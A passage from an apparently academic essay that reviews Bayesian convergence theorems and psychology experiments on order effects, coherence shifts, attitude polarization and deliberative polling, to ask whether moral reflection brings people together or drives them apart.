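The theorem uses a stricter measure, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two people give to any future event, including events that involve many flips. In QuantEcon's simulation, this gap falls only from 0.99 to 0.23 after 600 flips. The gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of flips, so reducing it to 0.01 would take about 340,000 flips.

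Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, argue that this result depends on the two people starting with a great deal in common. Rationality doesn't require Ines to regard as possible everything that Tom does. They prove that if she puts 90% of her probability on possibilities he allows for and 10% on ones he has ruled out, then she must think there is a 90% chance that they will come to agree and a 10% chance that they will end up as far apart as possible. This holds even if they agree about which observations are possible over any finite time.

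Two people can be as far apart as possible by the strict measure and still accept nearly the same bets. Suppose Tom thinks a coin could have any chance of heads, all equally likely, so he gives any exact value a probability of zero. Ines agrees, except that she puts 10% on the coin being exactly fair. If it is fair, she will become certain that heads will come up exactly half the time in the long run, while Tom will always give that a probability of zero. By the strict measure, they disagree completely. Yet both will predict a 50% chance of heads on the next flip, so they would bet in nearly the same way.

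Short runs of evidence can also make rational people's beliefs diverge. To adapt one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, suppose Ines thinks there is a 10% chance that a box contains a diamond, and Tom thinks there is a 90% chance. Before they flip a fair coin, both give a probability of 50% to the claim that the coin and the box will "match", meaning heads and a diamond or tails and no diamond. After the coin lands heads, Ines gives the claim 10% and Tom gives it 90%.

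Their disagreement on this question has grown from zero to 80 points, but they already disagreed about the box by 80 points, and that is still their largest disagreement about anything. The coin revealed the disagreement without increasing it. Some apparent cases of moral amplification may be like this, and the only way to tell is to ask enough questions beforehand.

### Doubts about what the evidence means

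Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees agreement about future evidence, which may not settle the question people care about. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show how large the gap can be between agreeing about future evidence and agreeing about that question.

Suppose Ines and Tom want to know which of A and B is true, and both start by giving each a 50% chance. They read a long series of reports, each of which favors A or B. Ines expects 70% to 72% of the reports to favor A if A is true, and 28% to 30% if B is true. Tom expects 73% to 75% if A is true, and 25% to 27% if B is true. Each also allows a 1% chance that they have misunderstood the reports, in which case all percentages are equally likely, whichever of A and B is true.

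In fact, 71% of the reports favor A. After 100 reports, both are more than 99% sure of A, because the difference between 71% and 74% is too small to notice in so few reports. After 10,000 reports, Ines is even surer. Tom can now tell that the percentage is outside both of his ranges, so he concludes that he must have misunderstood the reports, and his confidence in A falls back to about 50%. They agree completely about what the next report is likely to favor but disagree about what the reports show. If Tom had given a misunderstanding only a one-in-a-million chance, he would have taken longer to notice it, but his confidence would still have fallen back to about 50%.

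Acemoglu and colleagues proved that for any two learners who would otherwise agree, some arbitrarily small doubt about what the evidence means would make each nearly certain that their beliefs will end up substantially different. This can happen even if both learners expect the same percentages. The effect depends on how quickly the probabilities they assign fall as the percentages become more surprising. Tiny doubts have little effect if the probabilities fall quickly, as in a bell curve, but can cause permanent disagreement if the probabilities fall slowly.

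They also proved that two learners can become very close and stay that way for a long time before moving apart. Ines and Tom showed the reverse pattern when they started at 0.3 and 0.1, so researchers running a short study could mistake either pattern for its opposite.

Real people do begin to question evidence when they get too much of it. In an example from Acemoglu and colleagues, a university president hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. A candidate for promotion with three papers in it looks excellent, and one with five looks even better. If the candidate had 2,000, the president would start to doubt what she had heard about the journal. Similarly, Ines might take one clever argument for a horrible conclusion seriously. If she and Tom keep hearing clever arguments for every horrible conclusion, she may decide that cleverness is a poor guide to ethics, while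 he may decide that he shouldn't trust his sense of horror.

### Are moral arguments like shared evidence?

Moral arguments clearly differ from coin flips in some ways. Each new coin flip provides more information, but hearing the same argument again usually doesn't. The standard Bayesian learner also already knows everything that follows logically from what she believes. Most moral arguments derive conclusions from things people already accept, so she would learn nothing from them. Ines and Tom need to reflect partly because they don't already know everything that follows from their beliefs.

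If there are moral facts and people's intuitions are noisy signals of them, then Ines and Tom are trying to find out the same thing, and the results about Bayesian learners are at least relevant. But people have large doubts about which intuitions to trust, and Acemoglu and colleagues showed that even tiny doubts of this kind can prevent agreement. Ines and Tom also don't automatically share their evidence. If Ines finds a case horrifying and Tom doesn't, each has to decide how much the other's reaction counts.

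If there are no such facts, then Ines is trying to find out what she would value after reflection, and Tom is trying to find out what he would. They could share all their evidence and agree on both answers. Both might conclude that Ines would end up wanting a huge population of decent lives and Tom a smaller one of superb lives. They would still want different futures, even though they no longer disagreed about the facts.

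MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a popular middle position, that reflection would bring humans together with each other but not with aliens or AIs. They think their arguments make this less plausible than either alternative. If the target is very narrow, shared human preferences are too weak to bring everyone to it. Only something in the world itself could, and anything that did would probably work on aliens too. Their argument seems right for exact agreement. But in the random walk, a fairly weak pull was enough to stop the gap from growing much, and shared psychology might well provide one.

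### Telling the models apart

Two measurements of a gap aren't enough to identify the model. Suppose Ines and Tom have 4 disagreements after one year and 8 after four years. A square-root curve, a straight line and an exponential curve can all fit both numbers. By year 16, they would have 16 disagreements on the square-root curve, 24 on the straight line and 128 on the exponential curve, which is impossible on a list of a hundred questions. A researcher would need at least three measurements to tell these curves apart, and many more to detect a gap that first widens and then closes.

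Researchers could also test how long the effects of small pushes last by giving a random half of one group an extra argument at the start, giving a random half of another group the same argument much later, and comparing the effects at the end. In Pólya's urn, an early push matters much more than a late one. If there is a pull toward a common view, an early push matters less because its effect has had more time to wear off. If researchers can rerun the same person, the smallest push she doesn't recover from shows how far she was from the nearest border.

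An average R would hide much of this. Researchers also need to know how often pairs who start at a given distance end up on opposite sides, and how often copies of one person do. In the two-basin model, similar people rarely separate but end up very far apart when they do, so a study of twenty similar pairs would probably find only convergence.

To apply the Bayesian results, researchers would need different data, collected before anyone reflects. They could ask Ines and Tom what each would conclude if a principle turned out to imply something horrible, or if most people rejected it after thinking it over. If their answers match, each new argument should tend to bring them together. If Ines would give up the principle and Tom would stop trusting his horror, we should expect them to move apart, and neither will think the other has responded sensibly.

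## Experiments on the order and framing of moral questions

The easiest way to slightly change people's answers in an experiment is to change the order or wording of the questions. If half the participants read case A first and the other half read case B first, any difference between the two groups' answers that is too large to be chance must come from the order. Such differences are common. They compound only if the changed answers also change later ones, and far fewer experimenters have checked for that.

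### Order, wording and expertise

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral scenarios in different orders. The order shifted all three groups' judgments by similar amounts. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they looked for conditions that would shrink the effect, testing 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

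Every participant read two versions of the trolley case, with a runaway boxcar in place of the trolley. One was Switch, in which someone diverts the boxcar. The other was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into its path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person there. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

| Scenario | Average rating if read first | Average rating if read second | Difference in standard deviations |
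|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

People who had just condemned pushing the hiker (Push) were more likely to condemn diverting the boxcar (Switch). When Switch came first, 24% gave the two cases the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. The philosophers, including those who said they already had a stable opinion, were about as susceptible to this order effect as everyone else. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that later studies have confirmed these findings.

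Still, an order effect of this size adds little to disagreement between people. Two participants who read Push and Switch in the same order will disagree on whether the two actions are equally bad about 43% of the time, averaged over the two orders. Reading them in opposite orders raises this to about 47%.

Wording had a much stronger effect than order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also used scenarios in which, for example, a disease will kill 800 people. One program saves 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble in the first such scenario they read when the outcomes were described as deaths, but only 32% when they were described as people saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Two philosophers who read the same wording would choose differently about 38% of the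 time, and two who read different wordings about 60% of the time.

Everyone then read a second scenario with the opposite wording. The first wording carried over by pulling people's second choices toward their first ones, which narrowed the gap between the two wordings.

### Instructions to reflect

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told a random half of the participants to think about arguments on both sides, and about how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of each case. These participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the control group, with a median of 98 seconds for the first trolley scenario, compared with 49 for the control group.

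The order and framing effects did not shrink. The extra thought did change people's answers, since 39% of the reflective group rated their two trolley cases equally, compared with 54% of the control group. If we treat the control group as a stand-in for people who haven't reflected yet, we can roughly estimate R. Two randomly chosen people would disagree about whether the cases are equally bad about 50% of the time without the instructions and 48% of the time with them, so R is about 0.96. That is close to persistence, but the estimate applies only to an extra minute or so of thought.

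### Why some orders matter

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, in *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012), argued that earlier experiments showed an overlooked pattern. Order affects judgments of an action only when people normally find that action acceptable and the case just before it involves one they find unacceptable. For example, people judge Switch more harshly after Push, but they don't judge Push more leniently after Switch.

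The ratings above fit this pattern fairly well. The ratings for Switch moved by a full point, but those for Push and Drop also moved a little, and the differences were too large to attribute to chance.

If the effect occurs only when the unacceptable case comes immediately before the acceptable one, it should be short-lived. Ines might judge her 500th case more harshly because of the 499th, but the order of the first 498 wouldn't matter. Their order would have a lasting effect only if she took something from those cases, such as a principle, and used it again later.

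Another problem with treating these ratings as evidence of path dependence is that someone who reads Switch second has seen two cases, while someone who reads it first has seen only one. Horne and Livengood, in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (2017), distinguish these updating effects from true ordering effects, which remain after everyone has seen all the cases. They argue that the evidence for true ordering effects is weak. An updating effect could simply be learning, and Ines and Tom would have learned the same things once they had both read all the cases.

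### From cases to principles

After everybody had read all the cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked one question about the *doctrine of the double effect*, the principle that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. The doctrine is a standard explanation of why diverting the boxcar might be permissible when pushing the hiker isn't. If the order of the cases changes whether philosophers accept the doctrine, it could affect their judgment of every later case to which they apply the doctrine.

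Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. The order also changed the share who rated the two cases equally by 19 points, so most of that effect seems to have carried over to the principle. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of the philosophers endorsed a principle to justify verdicts they had already reached for other reasons.

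The philosophers had also read a pair of cases about moral luck, such as two drunk drivers, only one of whom kills somebody. Seventy percent endorsed the doctrine when the orders of both pairs encouraged people to treat the paired cases differently, compared with 28% when both orders encouraged people to treat them alike. The gap was almost as large among specialists in ethics, at 62% to 29%.

The increase from 16 points to 42 could be simple addition rather than compounding. If equal numbers of philosophers saw each combination of orders, the 42-point difference must equal the average effect of the trolley order plus the average effect of the moral luck order, whether or not the two reinforced each other. The trolley order accounts for 16 points, which leaves 26 for moral luck. The comparison also leaves out the philosophers whom the two orders pushed in opposite directions, who would be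 half of the total if the orders were random.

The larger experiment in 2015 didn't reproduce the effect on endorsement of the doctrine. Among philosophers, 59% endorsed it when Switch came first and 62% when Switch came second, a small difference in the opposite direction to the one expected. The margin of error extended to a 6-point shift in the expected direction, well short of the original 16. However, only 66 of the philosophers both read Push without the instructions to reflect and didn't know about earlier research of this kind. Their answers were almost identical in the two orders, but the group was too small to rule out the original result. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also point out that the new questionnaire left out the moral luck cases and put the disease scenarios before the question about the doctrine.

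The principles people endorsed could depend on which cases they had read. Among philosophers, 32% of those who had read Drop said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way was morally better than doing it less personally, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. But this difference came from reading different cases, so it would disappear if everyone eventually read both.

The order in which people consider moral cases reliably changes their verdicts about some of them. The evidence on whether it also changes their principles comes mainly from one study that found an effect and a larger one that failed to replicate it.

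### A single counterexample

Considering a case can change people's principles even if the order doesn't matter. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) asked people how strongly they agreed that in life-or-death situations one should do whatever it takes to save the most lives. Most people agree strongly with this. Some participants had just considered a dilemma in which a surgeon could save five patients by killing another for his organs, which nearly everyone thinks is wrong.

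Those who had read the dilemma agreed less with the principle, by 0.79 standard deviations, and the difference was still 0.59 about six hours later. In a second experiment, if one person were chosen at random from each group, the one who hadn't read the dilemma would rate the principle higher about 80% of the time, both immediately and six hours later. With no effect, that figure would be 50%. It was 67% for people asked only after the delay, so the dilemma had an effect even on people who hadn't been prompted to reconsider the principle straight away.

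About two thirds of the participants did not return for the second session, although their ratings did not differ reliably from those of the participants who did. The wording of the principle is a bigger concern because, as Horne and colleagues acknowledge, some people may not have taken "whatever means necessary" to include killing an innocent person. For them, the dilemma may have clarified what the principle meant without changing their values.

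This is the best evidence in these experiments that a judgment about a case can change a principle for more than a few minutes. But it isn't evidence that people diverge, because the dilemma moves most people in the same direction. If Ines reads it in the morning and Tom reads it in the afternoon, they may disagree only until Tom has read it. Compounding would also require Ines's weaker belief in the principle to change her verdict on a new case, which Horne and colleagues didn't test.

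### Arguments that come to support the verdict

An experiment on legal decisions came closer to tracing how one judgment affects others. *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (Holyoak and Simon, 1999) studied *coherence shifts*, in which people nearing a verdict change their ratings of ambiguous arguments so that more of the arguments support it.

The experiments used a made-up lawsuit in which a software company called Quest goes bankrupt after an investor named Smith posts a negative message about it online. Quest sues him for libel. The two sides disagree about six points, including whether the message was true, whether Smith was vindictive, and whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

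Before the students heard about the lawsuit, they rated general versions of these claims from −5 to 5. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the claims again. The table shows the difference between two groups' average ratings. A positive number means the first group was more favorable to Quest.

| Experiment | Groups | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (48 students) | Sided with Quest or with Smith | 0.57 | 2.98 |
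| 2 (19 students, first ratings a week earlier) | Sided with Quest or with Smith | −0.04 | 1.97 |
| 3 (64 students) | Read that Smith had a bad history or a good one | −0.28 | 1.64 |

In the first experiment, R is about 5.2. The students split almost evenly in their verdicts, and three quarters of them were very confident. Holyoak and Simon told some of the students to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding. Those students' ratings had already shifted by then, so they weren't just justifying their verdicts afterward.

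But these gaps are poor evidence that small initial differences grow. In the first two experiments, Holyoak and Simon grouped people by their eventual verdicts, so the groups were bound to end far apart if their ratings agreed with their verdicts. In the second experiment, the groups began almost level, with the future Quest supporters very slightly less favorable to Quest. In the third, the initial gap was also in the opposite direction to the final one, and the information about Smith's history, which Holyoak and Simon had assigned at random, separated the groups. The table's ratings for that experiment leave out Smith's motive, so the information also affected ratings of points other than the one it was mainly about.

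One finding resembles amplification. In the first experiment, participants who later sided with Quest already favored regulating the Internet more than those who later sided with Smith, with average ratings of 1.96 and −1.09. A smaller difference on the same question predicted the verdict in the third experiment. Holyoak and Simon suggest that this disagreement could have led to the others. If they are right, it helped determine the verdict, and participants then adjusted their views on the other points to fit the verdict. That would be a real increase in the number of disagreements, but it started from a large difference over regulation.

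They also built a computer simulation in which a slightly stronger objection to regulation grew into a firm verdict for Smith. But the program included some randomness, and other runs from the same starting point reached the opposite verdict, so part of the final gap would be due to luck, as with two copies of Ines.

Holyoak and Simon tested whether the shifts carried over by giving the students in the third experiment a second dispute, about how large a bonus an Internet company owed its employees. The comparison with newspapers and telephone systems came up again. Students who had read about the bad Smith sided with the newspaper comparison 66% of the time, and those who had read about the good Smith did so 50% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups did differ by 0.68 points on whether the employees deserved credit for the company's profits, a question with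 no obvious connection to Smith's character.

Holyoak and Simon traced a chain of six links from Smith's history to this last judgment. A change of one standard deviation at the start of the chain produced an estimated change of only 0.04 standard deviations at the end, so each link passed on about 58% of the effect on average. The influence fades along a single chain like this, so small differences would compound only if one judgment affected many others, as when someone uses one principle to answer twenty questions.

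The students also misremembered where they had started. In the second experiment, the two groups' first ratings were almost the same, but when Holyoak and Simon asked the students to recall them, the groups' answers were 0.96 apart. Researchers who used the recalled ratings to measure the starting gap would get an R of about 2 and miss most of the divergence. Ines and Tom might likewise conclude after ten thousand years that they had always disagreed.

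### How long the shifts last

Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, looked for coherence shifts in choices between two jobs. On a scale where higher numbers mean more support for the chosen job, the average rating of the jobs' features rose from 0.41 before the decision to 0.95 when people decided, then fell to 0.10 a week later. In another experiment, with 82 students, the shifts faded within 15 minutes.

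These preferences concerned things like commuting and office space, and the researchers told the students that both jobs were no longer available, so the students had no decision left to defend. A moral verdict that someone has announced to friends might last longer. One kind of rating, the importance people gave to the features on which their chosen job did worse, had fallen and barely recovered a week later.

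People can still change their minds during a decision, even as they make their beliefs coherent. In *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, when people changed which verdict they preferred, their ratings of the evidence changed to match. If moral judgments work the same way, Ines's arguments may shift to support her current view without preventing her from changing it.

### Judgments that survive reframing

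Joanna Demaree-Cotton replied in 2016 to philosophers who think framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable. She argued that most judgments would be the same under either framing, even in experiments that find an effect. In the trolley ratings, for example, changing the order moved 21% of people from one answer to the other on whether Push and Switch were equally bad. If nobody moved in the opposite direction, the other 79% would have given the same answer either way.

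This is a good reply to the idea that order determines most moral judgments, but a weaker one to the argument that differences compound. If a conclusion depends on five separate judgments, each with a 79% chance of surviving a change of order, the chance that all five survive is only about 31%. But experimenters choose these cases because people find them difficult, so most of the judgments Ines relies on are probably more stable.

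Psychologists once reported that holding a hot coffee or sitting at a dirty desk could change people's moral judgments. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, points out that these *priming effects* have failed to replicate, while framing effects have held up. This weakens the suggestion that trivial features of someone's surroundings would change where her reflection leads.

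Knobe also argues that framing effects don't necessarily mean that people's intuitions are unstable. He finds the safe program right when the description counts lives saved, finds the gamble right when it counts deaths, and is sure that the wording can't make a difference. He has all three intuitions at once, even though they contradict each other. If Ines and Tom are like him, the wording they saw first needn't lead them to different answers once they have read both descriptions. But they would still have to give up one of the three intuitions, and they might not choose the same one.

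## Experiments on further thought and discussion

Changing the order or wording of a question shows how easily a judgment shifts, but it gives people little new to think about. Other researchers have given people more time, more reasons or other people to talk to, and then checked whether their opinions diverged.

### Thinking alone

In the 1970s, the psychologist Abraham Tesser and his colleagues found that people's feelings about something often become more extreme just from thinking about it. In *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, Tesser and Cowan (1975) had 64 students read four or eight adjectives about each of several fictitious people and rate each person from −7 (dislike strongly) to 7 (like strongly). The researchers then picked people whom a student had rated 3 or 4 points from neutral. The student either thought about that person for 90 seconds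 or answered an unrelated questionnaire, and then rated the person again.

After 90 seconds of thought, 52% of the ratings had become more extreme in their original direction, compared with 39% after the questionnaire. The difference came almost entirely from the shorter descriptions. With four adjectives, the average rating moved 0.53 points away from neutral after thought and 0.34 points toward neutral after the questionnaire. With eight adjectives, it moved about 0.13 points toward neutral after either task.

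Suppose Ines rates someone 3 and Tom rates the same person −3. At these average rates, 90 seconds of thought about four adjectives would widen the gap from 6 points to about 7.1, an R of 1.18. With eight adjectives, the gap would shrink to about 5.75.

Tesser and Cowan's explanation is that people fill in a incomplete description with details that suit how they already feel, and four adjectives leave more to fill in than eight. However, students who had thought about a person didn't list more thoughts that fitted their feelings than students who had answered the questionnaire. Tesser and Cowan attributed this to the way they collected the lists, so it remains uncertain whether people fill in details as they suggest.

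Thought pushed ratings away from neutral, but not necessarily away from each other. If Ines rates someone 4 and Tom rates them 3, both above neutral, both ratings will tend to rise and the gap may stay the same. People move apart when they start on opposite sides of neutral, which acts like the border in the model with two basins of attraction.

*A Little Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing* (Lu, 2015) reviews later studies that found the same effect for political issues, paintings and people's opinions of themselves. The effect is weaker when people have the thing they are thinking about in front of them, expect to have to defend their opinion, or have values that conflict on the issue. Someone weighing principles against cases with every relevant fact at hand is usually in at least one of these situations. The kind of thinking matters too. In an experiment on alcohol and food in *Message-induced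 polarization and depolarization* (Min, 2005), mere thought made attitudes slightly more extreme, while analyzing reasons made them slightly less so.

These results suggest that idealized reflection would polarize people less than idle thought does. But Tesser also found that the longer people thought about something, the more likely their attitude toward it was to become more extreme. His experiments lasted minutes, so we can't tell from them whether the effect would level off or keep growing over years.

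### Reading reasons

Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, had participants choose between two options in a moral dilemma. Some then read only reasons for the option they had chosen, some only reasons for the other option, and some both. Opposing reasons changed more decisions than supporting ones, but most people kept their original decision whichever reasons they read.

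So if Ines and Tom choose different options, they will probably still disagree after reading the case for each, and R for their decisions will be near 1. But their confidence can change even if their choices don't. Suppose Ines is 60% sure that the first option is right and Tom is 60% sure that the second is. If each becomes 90% sure, neither changes their decision, but the gap between the probabilities they give the first option grows from 20 points to 80.

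Rehren (2020) measured how stable people's moral judgments are over time and found that the changes weren't easy to explain as people changing their minds in light of reasons. Such changes could make the judgments of two copies of Ines diverge just as easily as those of Ines and Tom.

Longer or more active engagement seems to do more than reading a list. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) found that teaching people philosophy can change their views (*Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*). According to PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski found that people became more sensitive to moral norms when asked to think about reasons for their choices in moral dilemmas. Thinking about reasons, like reading the surgeon dilemma, could move Ines and Tom in the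 same direction without changing the gap between them.

### The same evidence for both sides

The best-known evidence that thinking drives people apart comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They gave two made-up studies to 48 undergraduates, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. One study suggested that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't.

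Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the procedure. Lord and colleagues picked the students from a larger group of 151 for their strong and consistent views. The students first read a card with one study's result, such as the murder rates in ten pairs of neighboring states with and without the death penalty. A second card described the method, critics' objections and the researchers' reply. The students then did the same with the other study. After each card, they rated how much their opinion had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8.

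Supporters of the death penalty found the study in favor of deterrence more convincing than the one against it, by 3.2 points. Opponents preferred the study against deterrence, by 2.2 points. This is *biased assimilation*, in which people judge evidence more favorably when it fits what they already believe. After reading everything, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favor of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

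When the students had seen only the results, both groups said they had moved toward whichever result they had just read. A result in favor of deterrence moved supporters by 1.3 points and opponents by 0.4, and a result against it moved supporters by 0.7 points and opponents by 0.9 in the other direction. After reading about the methods and objections, each group said instead that both studies had strengthened its original view.

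If the students' reports were accurate, this would be worrying for anyone who expects people to converge as they learn more. Both sides seem to have used the extra detail to dismiss the study they disliked.

### Reported and measured change

Lord and colleagues asked students how much they thought their opinions had changed. Researchers can instead ask for people's opinions before and after reading the evidence and calculate the difference. The two methods can give different results, perhaps because a supporter who has just read a study she considers weak says she is "more in favor" to show which side she is on.

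Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies on two controversial issues. People again judged the evidence in a biased way, and on the death penalty they again reported becoming more extreme. But according to Guess and Coppock, neither this replication nor any other that compared opinions before and after people saw the evidence has found that they polarized.

*Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) distinguishes people whose moderate views become extreme from people who start with no view and form a moderate one. Kuhn and Lao call only the first change genuine polarization, and they found that it is infrequent. Two undecided people who form moderate views on opposite sides have moved further apart, but neither has become an extremist.

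Measurements of change can hide real polarization. People who give extreme answers once tend to give slightly more moderate ones the next time, partly by chance, and people already at the end of a scale can't move further out. Guess and Coppock avoided these problems by randomly assigning people different mixtures of studies for and against the death penalty and comparing the groups. Supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they received.

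In that experiment, 118 people read the same mixture of studies as the original students. They reported even larger changes, with supporters moving 2.6 points further in favor and opponents 3.1 points further against. The original result therefore replicates almost perfectly, but it only shows how people say their opinions changed. Relying on these reports makes the divergence look larger than it was, whereas relying on people's memories in the lawsuit experiments on coherence shifts made it look smaller.

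People can judge evidence in a biased way without polarizing. Guess and Coppock point out that somebody can rate a study as poor and still let it influence her. Ines, for example, may spend ten minutes complaining about a study's methods and still end up slightly less sure of her view.

The newest of these results show people shifting their beliefs toward strong evidence. *Conflicting Evidence May Not Change Minds but Strong Evidence Can* (HWS News, 2025) reports that Stephanie Anglin was so surprised to find this in her 2019 research that she checked whether she had coded her data wrong. She and three former students have since replicated the finding in studies of the death penalty, gun control and violence in video games, and in many cases the shift was still there the next day. Anglin gave people evidence that all pointed the same way, and she doubts that two studies with opposing findings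 should change anyone's mind.

Evidence can still fail to persuade people. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports that hostility between the parties weakens the effect of evidence. But evidence against a belief rarely seems to strengthen it. *Confronting Core Issues* cites a 2019 test by Wood and Porter of more than 50 political claims, in which corrections made people's beliefs more accurate.

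The later experiments mostly find that initial differences persist rather than grow. None of this is evidence of convergence, because people who all move toward the same evidence can stay as far apart as before. The experiments are also about factual questions, such as whether executions deter murder, on which people can be shown to be wrong. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that people who polarize in response to mixed evidence aren't necessarily biased, so removing everybody's biases might not prevent polarization.

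### Talking to people who agree

Discussion exposes people to arguments they wouldn't have thought of by themselves, and which arguments they hear depends on who else takes part. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007, *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*) brought together 63 people in Colorado to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, met separately from groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Discussion made the Boulder participants more liberal and the Colorado Springs participants more conservative on all three issues.

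Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) later added in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that opinions within the liberal and conservative camps became much more alike. The gap therefore shrank between people who talked to each other and grew between people who didn't. Suppose the average gap between two people from the same city fell from 2 points to 1, while the average gap between people from different cities rose from 6 to 7. If half of all pairs come from the same city, the average gap over all pairs is 4 both before and after, so a researcher who looked only at that average would wrongly conclude that discussion had no effect.

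Cass Sunstein offers two explanations for this *group polarization*. In a room full of people who favor a carbon tax, most of the arguments mentioned will support the tax, so each person hears several new reasons for her view and hardly any against it. People also compare themselves with the rest of the group and adjust their opinions to fit in. This adjustment can't be only in what people say publicly, because the participants' anonymous opinions became more extreme too.

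### America in One Room

Fishkin, Siu and their colleagues ran a very different sort of discussion in Dallas in September 2019, called America in One Room. It was a *deliberative poll*, in which a representative sample of the public answers a questionnaire, discusses the issues under favorable conditions and then answers it again. Their paper *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) reports the results for 523 registered voters who attended and a control group of 844 who answered the questions but didn't attend.

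The participants spent a long weekend in randomly assigned groups of about 13. They read briefing materials that gave the best arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views had checked these materials. Moderators made sure the groups covered both sides, and the moderators did not share their own opinions. Each group also agreed on questions to ask panels of competing experts. Nobody voted or tried to reach a consensus, and people gave their final opinions in confidential questionnaires.

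Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). On 26 of these, Democrats and Republicans began on opposite sides, with at least 15% of each party at the extreme. Averaging the party gaps that Fishkin and colleagues report gives the following values of R.

| Topic | Polarized proposals | Average gap before | Average gap after | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 5 | 3.79 | 2.52 | 0.66 |
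| Environment | 6 | 4.11 | 3.74 | 0.91 |
| Economy and taxes | 7 | 3.69 | 2.73 | 0.74 |
| Health care | 5 | 4.15 | 3.06 | 0.74 |
| Foreign policy | 3 | 4.11 | 3.17 | 0.77 |
| All | 26 | 3.95 | 3.04 | 0.77 |

The control group's answers barely changed, which suggests that the gaps shrank by more than the small amount we might expect by chance for the most divisive proposals. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21 proposals, where they had disagreed less to begin with.

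The two parties rarely both moved toward the middle. Support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 7.1 to 4.7 among Republicans and from 3.3 to 2.4 among Democrats, who already opposed the idea. Support for giving every newborn a savings bond fell by 3.3 points among Democrats and 1.3 among Republicans. In both cases the parties moved in the same direction, and the gap shrank because the party that started out more in favor moved more. Both parties also became less favorable to the Green New Deal, a plan for large investments in infrastructure and renewable energy, but the gap grew from 4.6 to 5.0 because Republicans, who already favored it less, moved more.

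A shared shift could come from better information or from a slant in the materials. Participants moved left on immigration and foreign policy but right on the economy, so a simple political slant is unlikely. More than 90% of them strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group.

Fishkin and colleagues emphasize that people who began at 0 or 10 moved closer together on all 26 proposals. But two people at opposite ends of a scale can't move further apart, so any change would have brought them closer. They changed much more than similar people in the control group, which is impressive, but it isn't evidence that they would have converged if the scale had more room at the ends.

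The gap between party averages can also shrink while the members of one party grow further apart. If Republicans had all agreed about refugees and half of them then moved toward the Democrats' view, the party averages would be closer, but Republicans would disagree with each other. The R of 0.77 describes the average Democrat and the average Republican, not two people picked at random.

Some of the convergence probably didn't come from changes in values either. Support among Democrats fell for several expensive proposals, partly out of concern for the national debt. Their support for a national $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%, partly because conditions vary from place to place. They may have cared about the poor just as much as before. This supports the argument that many disagreements rest on missing information, but provides little evidence about people who disagree when they have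 the same information.

### Ten months later

The changes in opinion mostly didn't last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) averaged each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Over the weekend, people with liberal scores tended to move right and people with conservative scores tended to move left. By July 2020, ten months later, they had moved much of the way back. On immigration, the average score fell from 4.34 to 3.17 and then rose to 4.01, so less than a third of the change was left. When participants are compared with the control group, the long-term effects on their opinions seem to have disappeared.

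A year later, however, the participants' voting intentions and actual votes still differed from the control group's, which Fishkin and colleagues attribute to greater engagement with politics. Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, a later account of the project, reports that similar events on climate change and democratic reform also reduced polarization, and that the climate event affected how people voted a year later.

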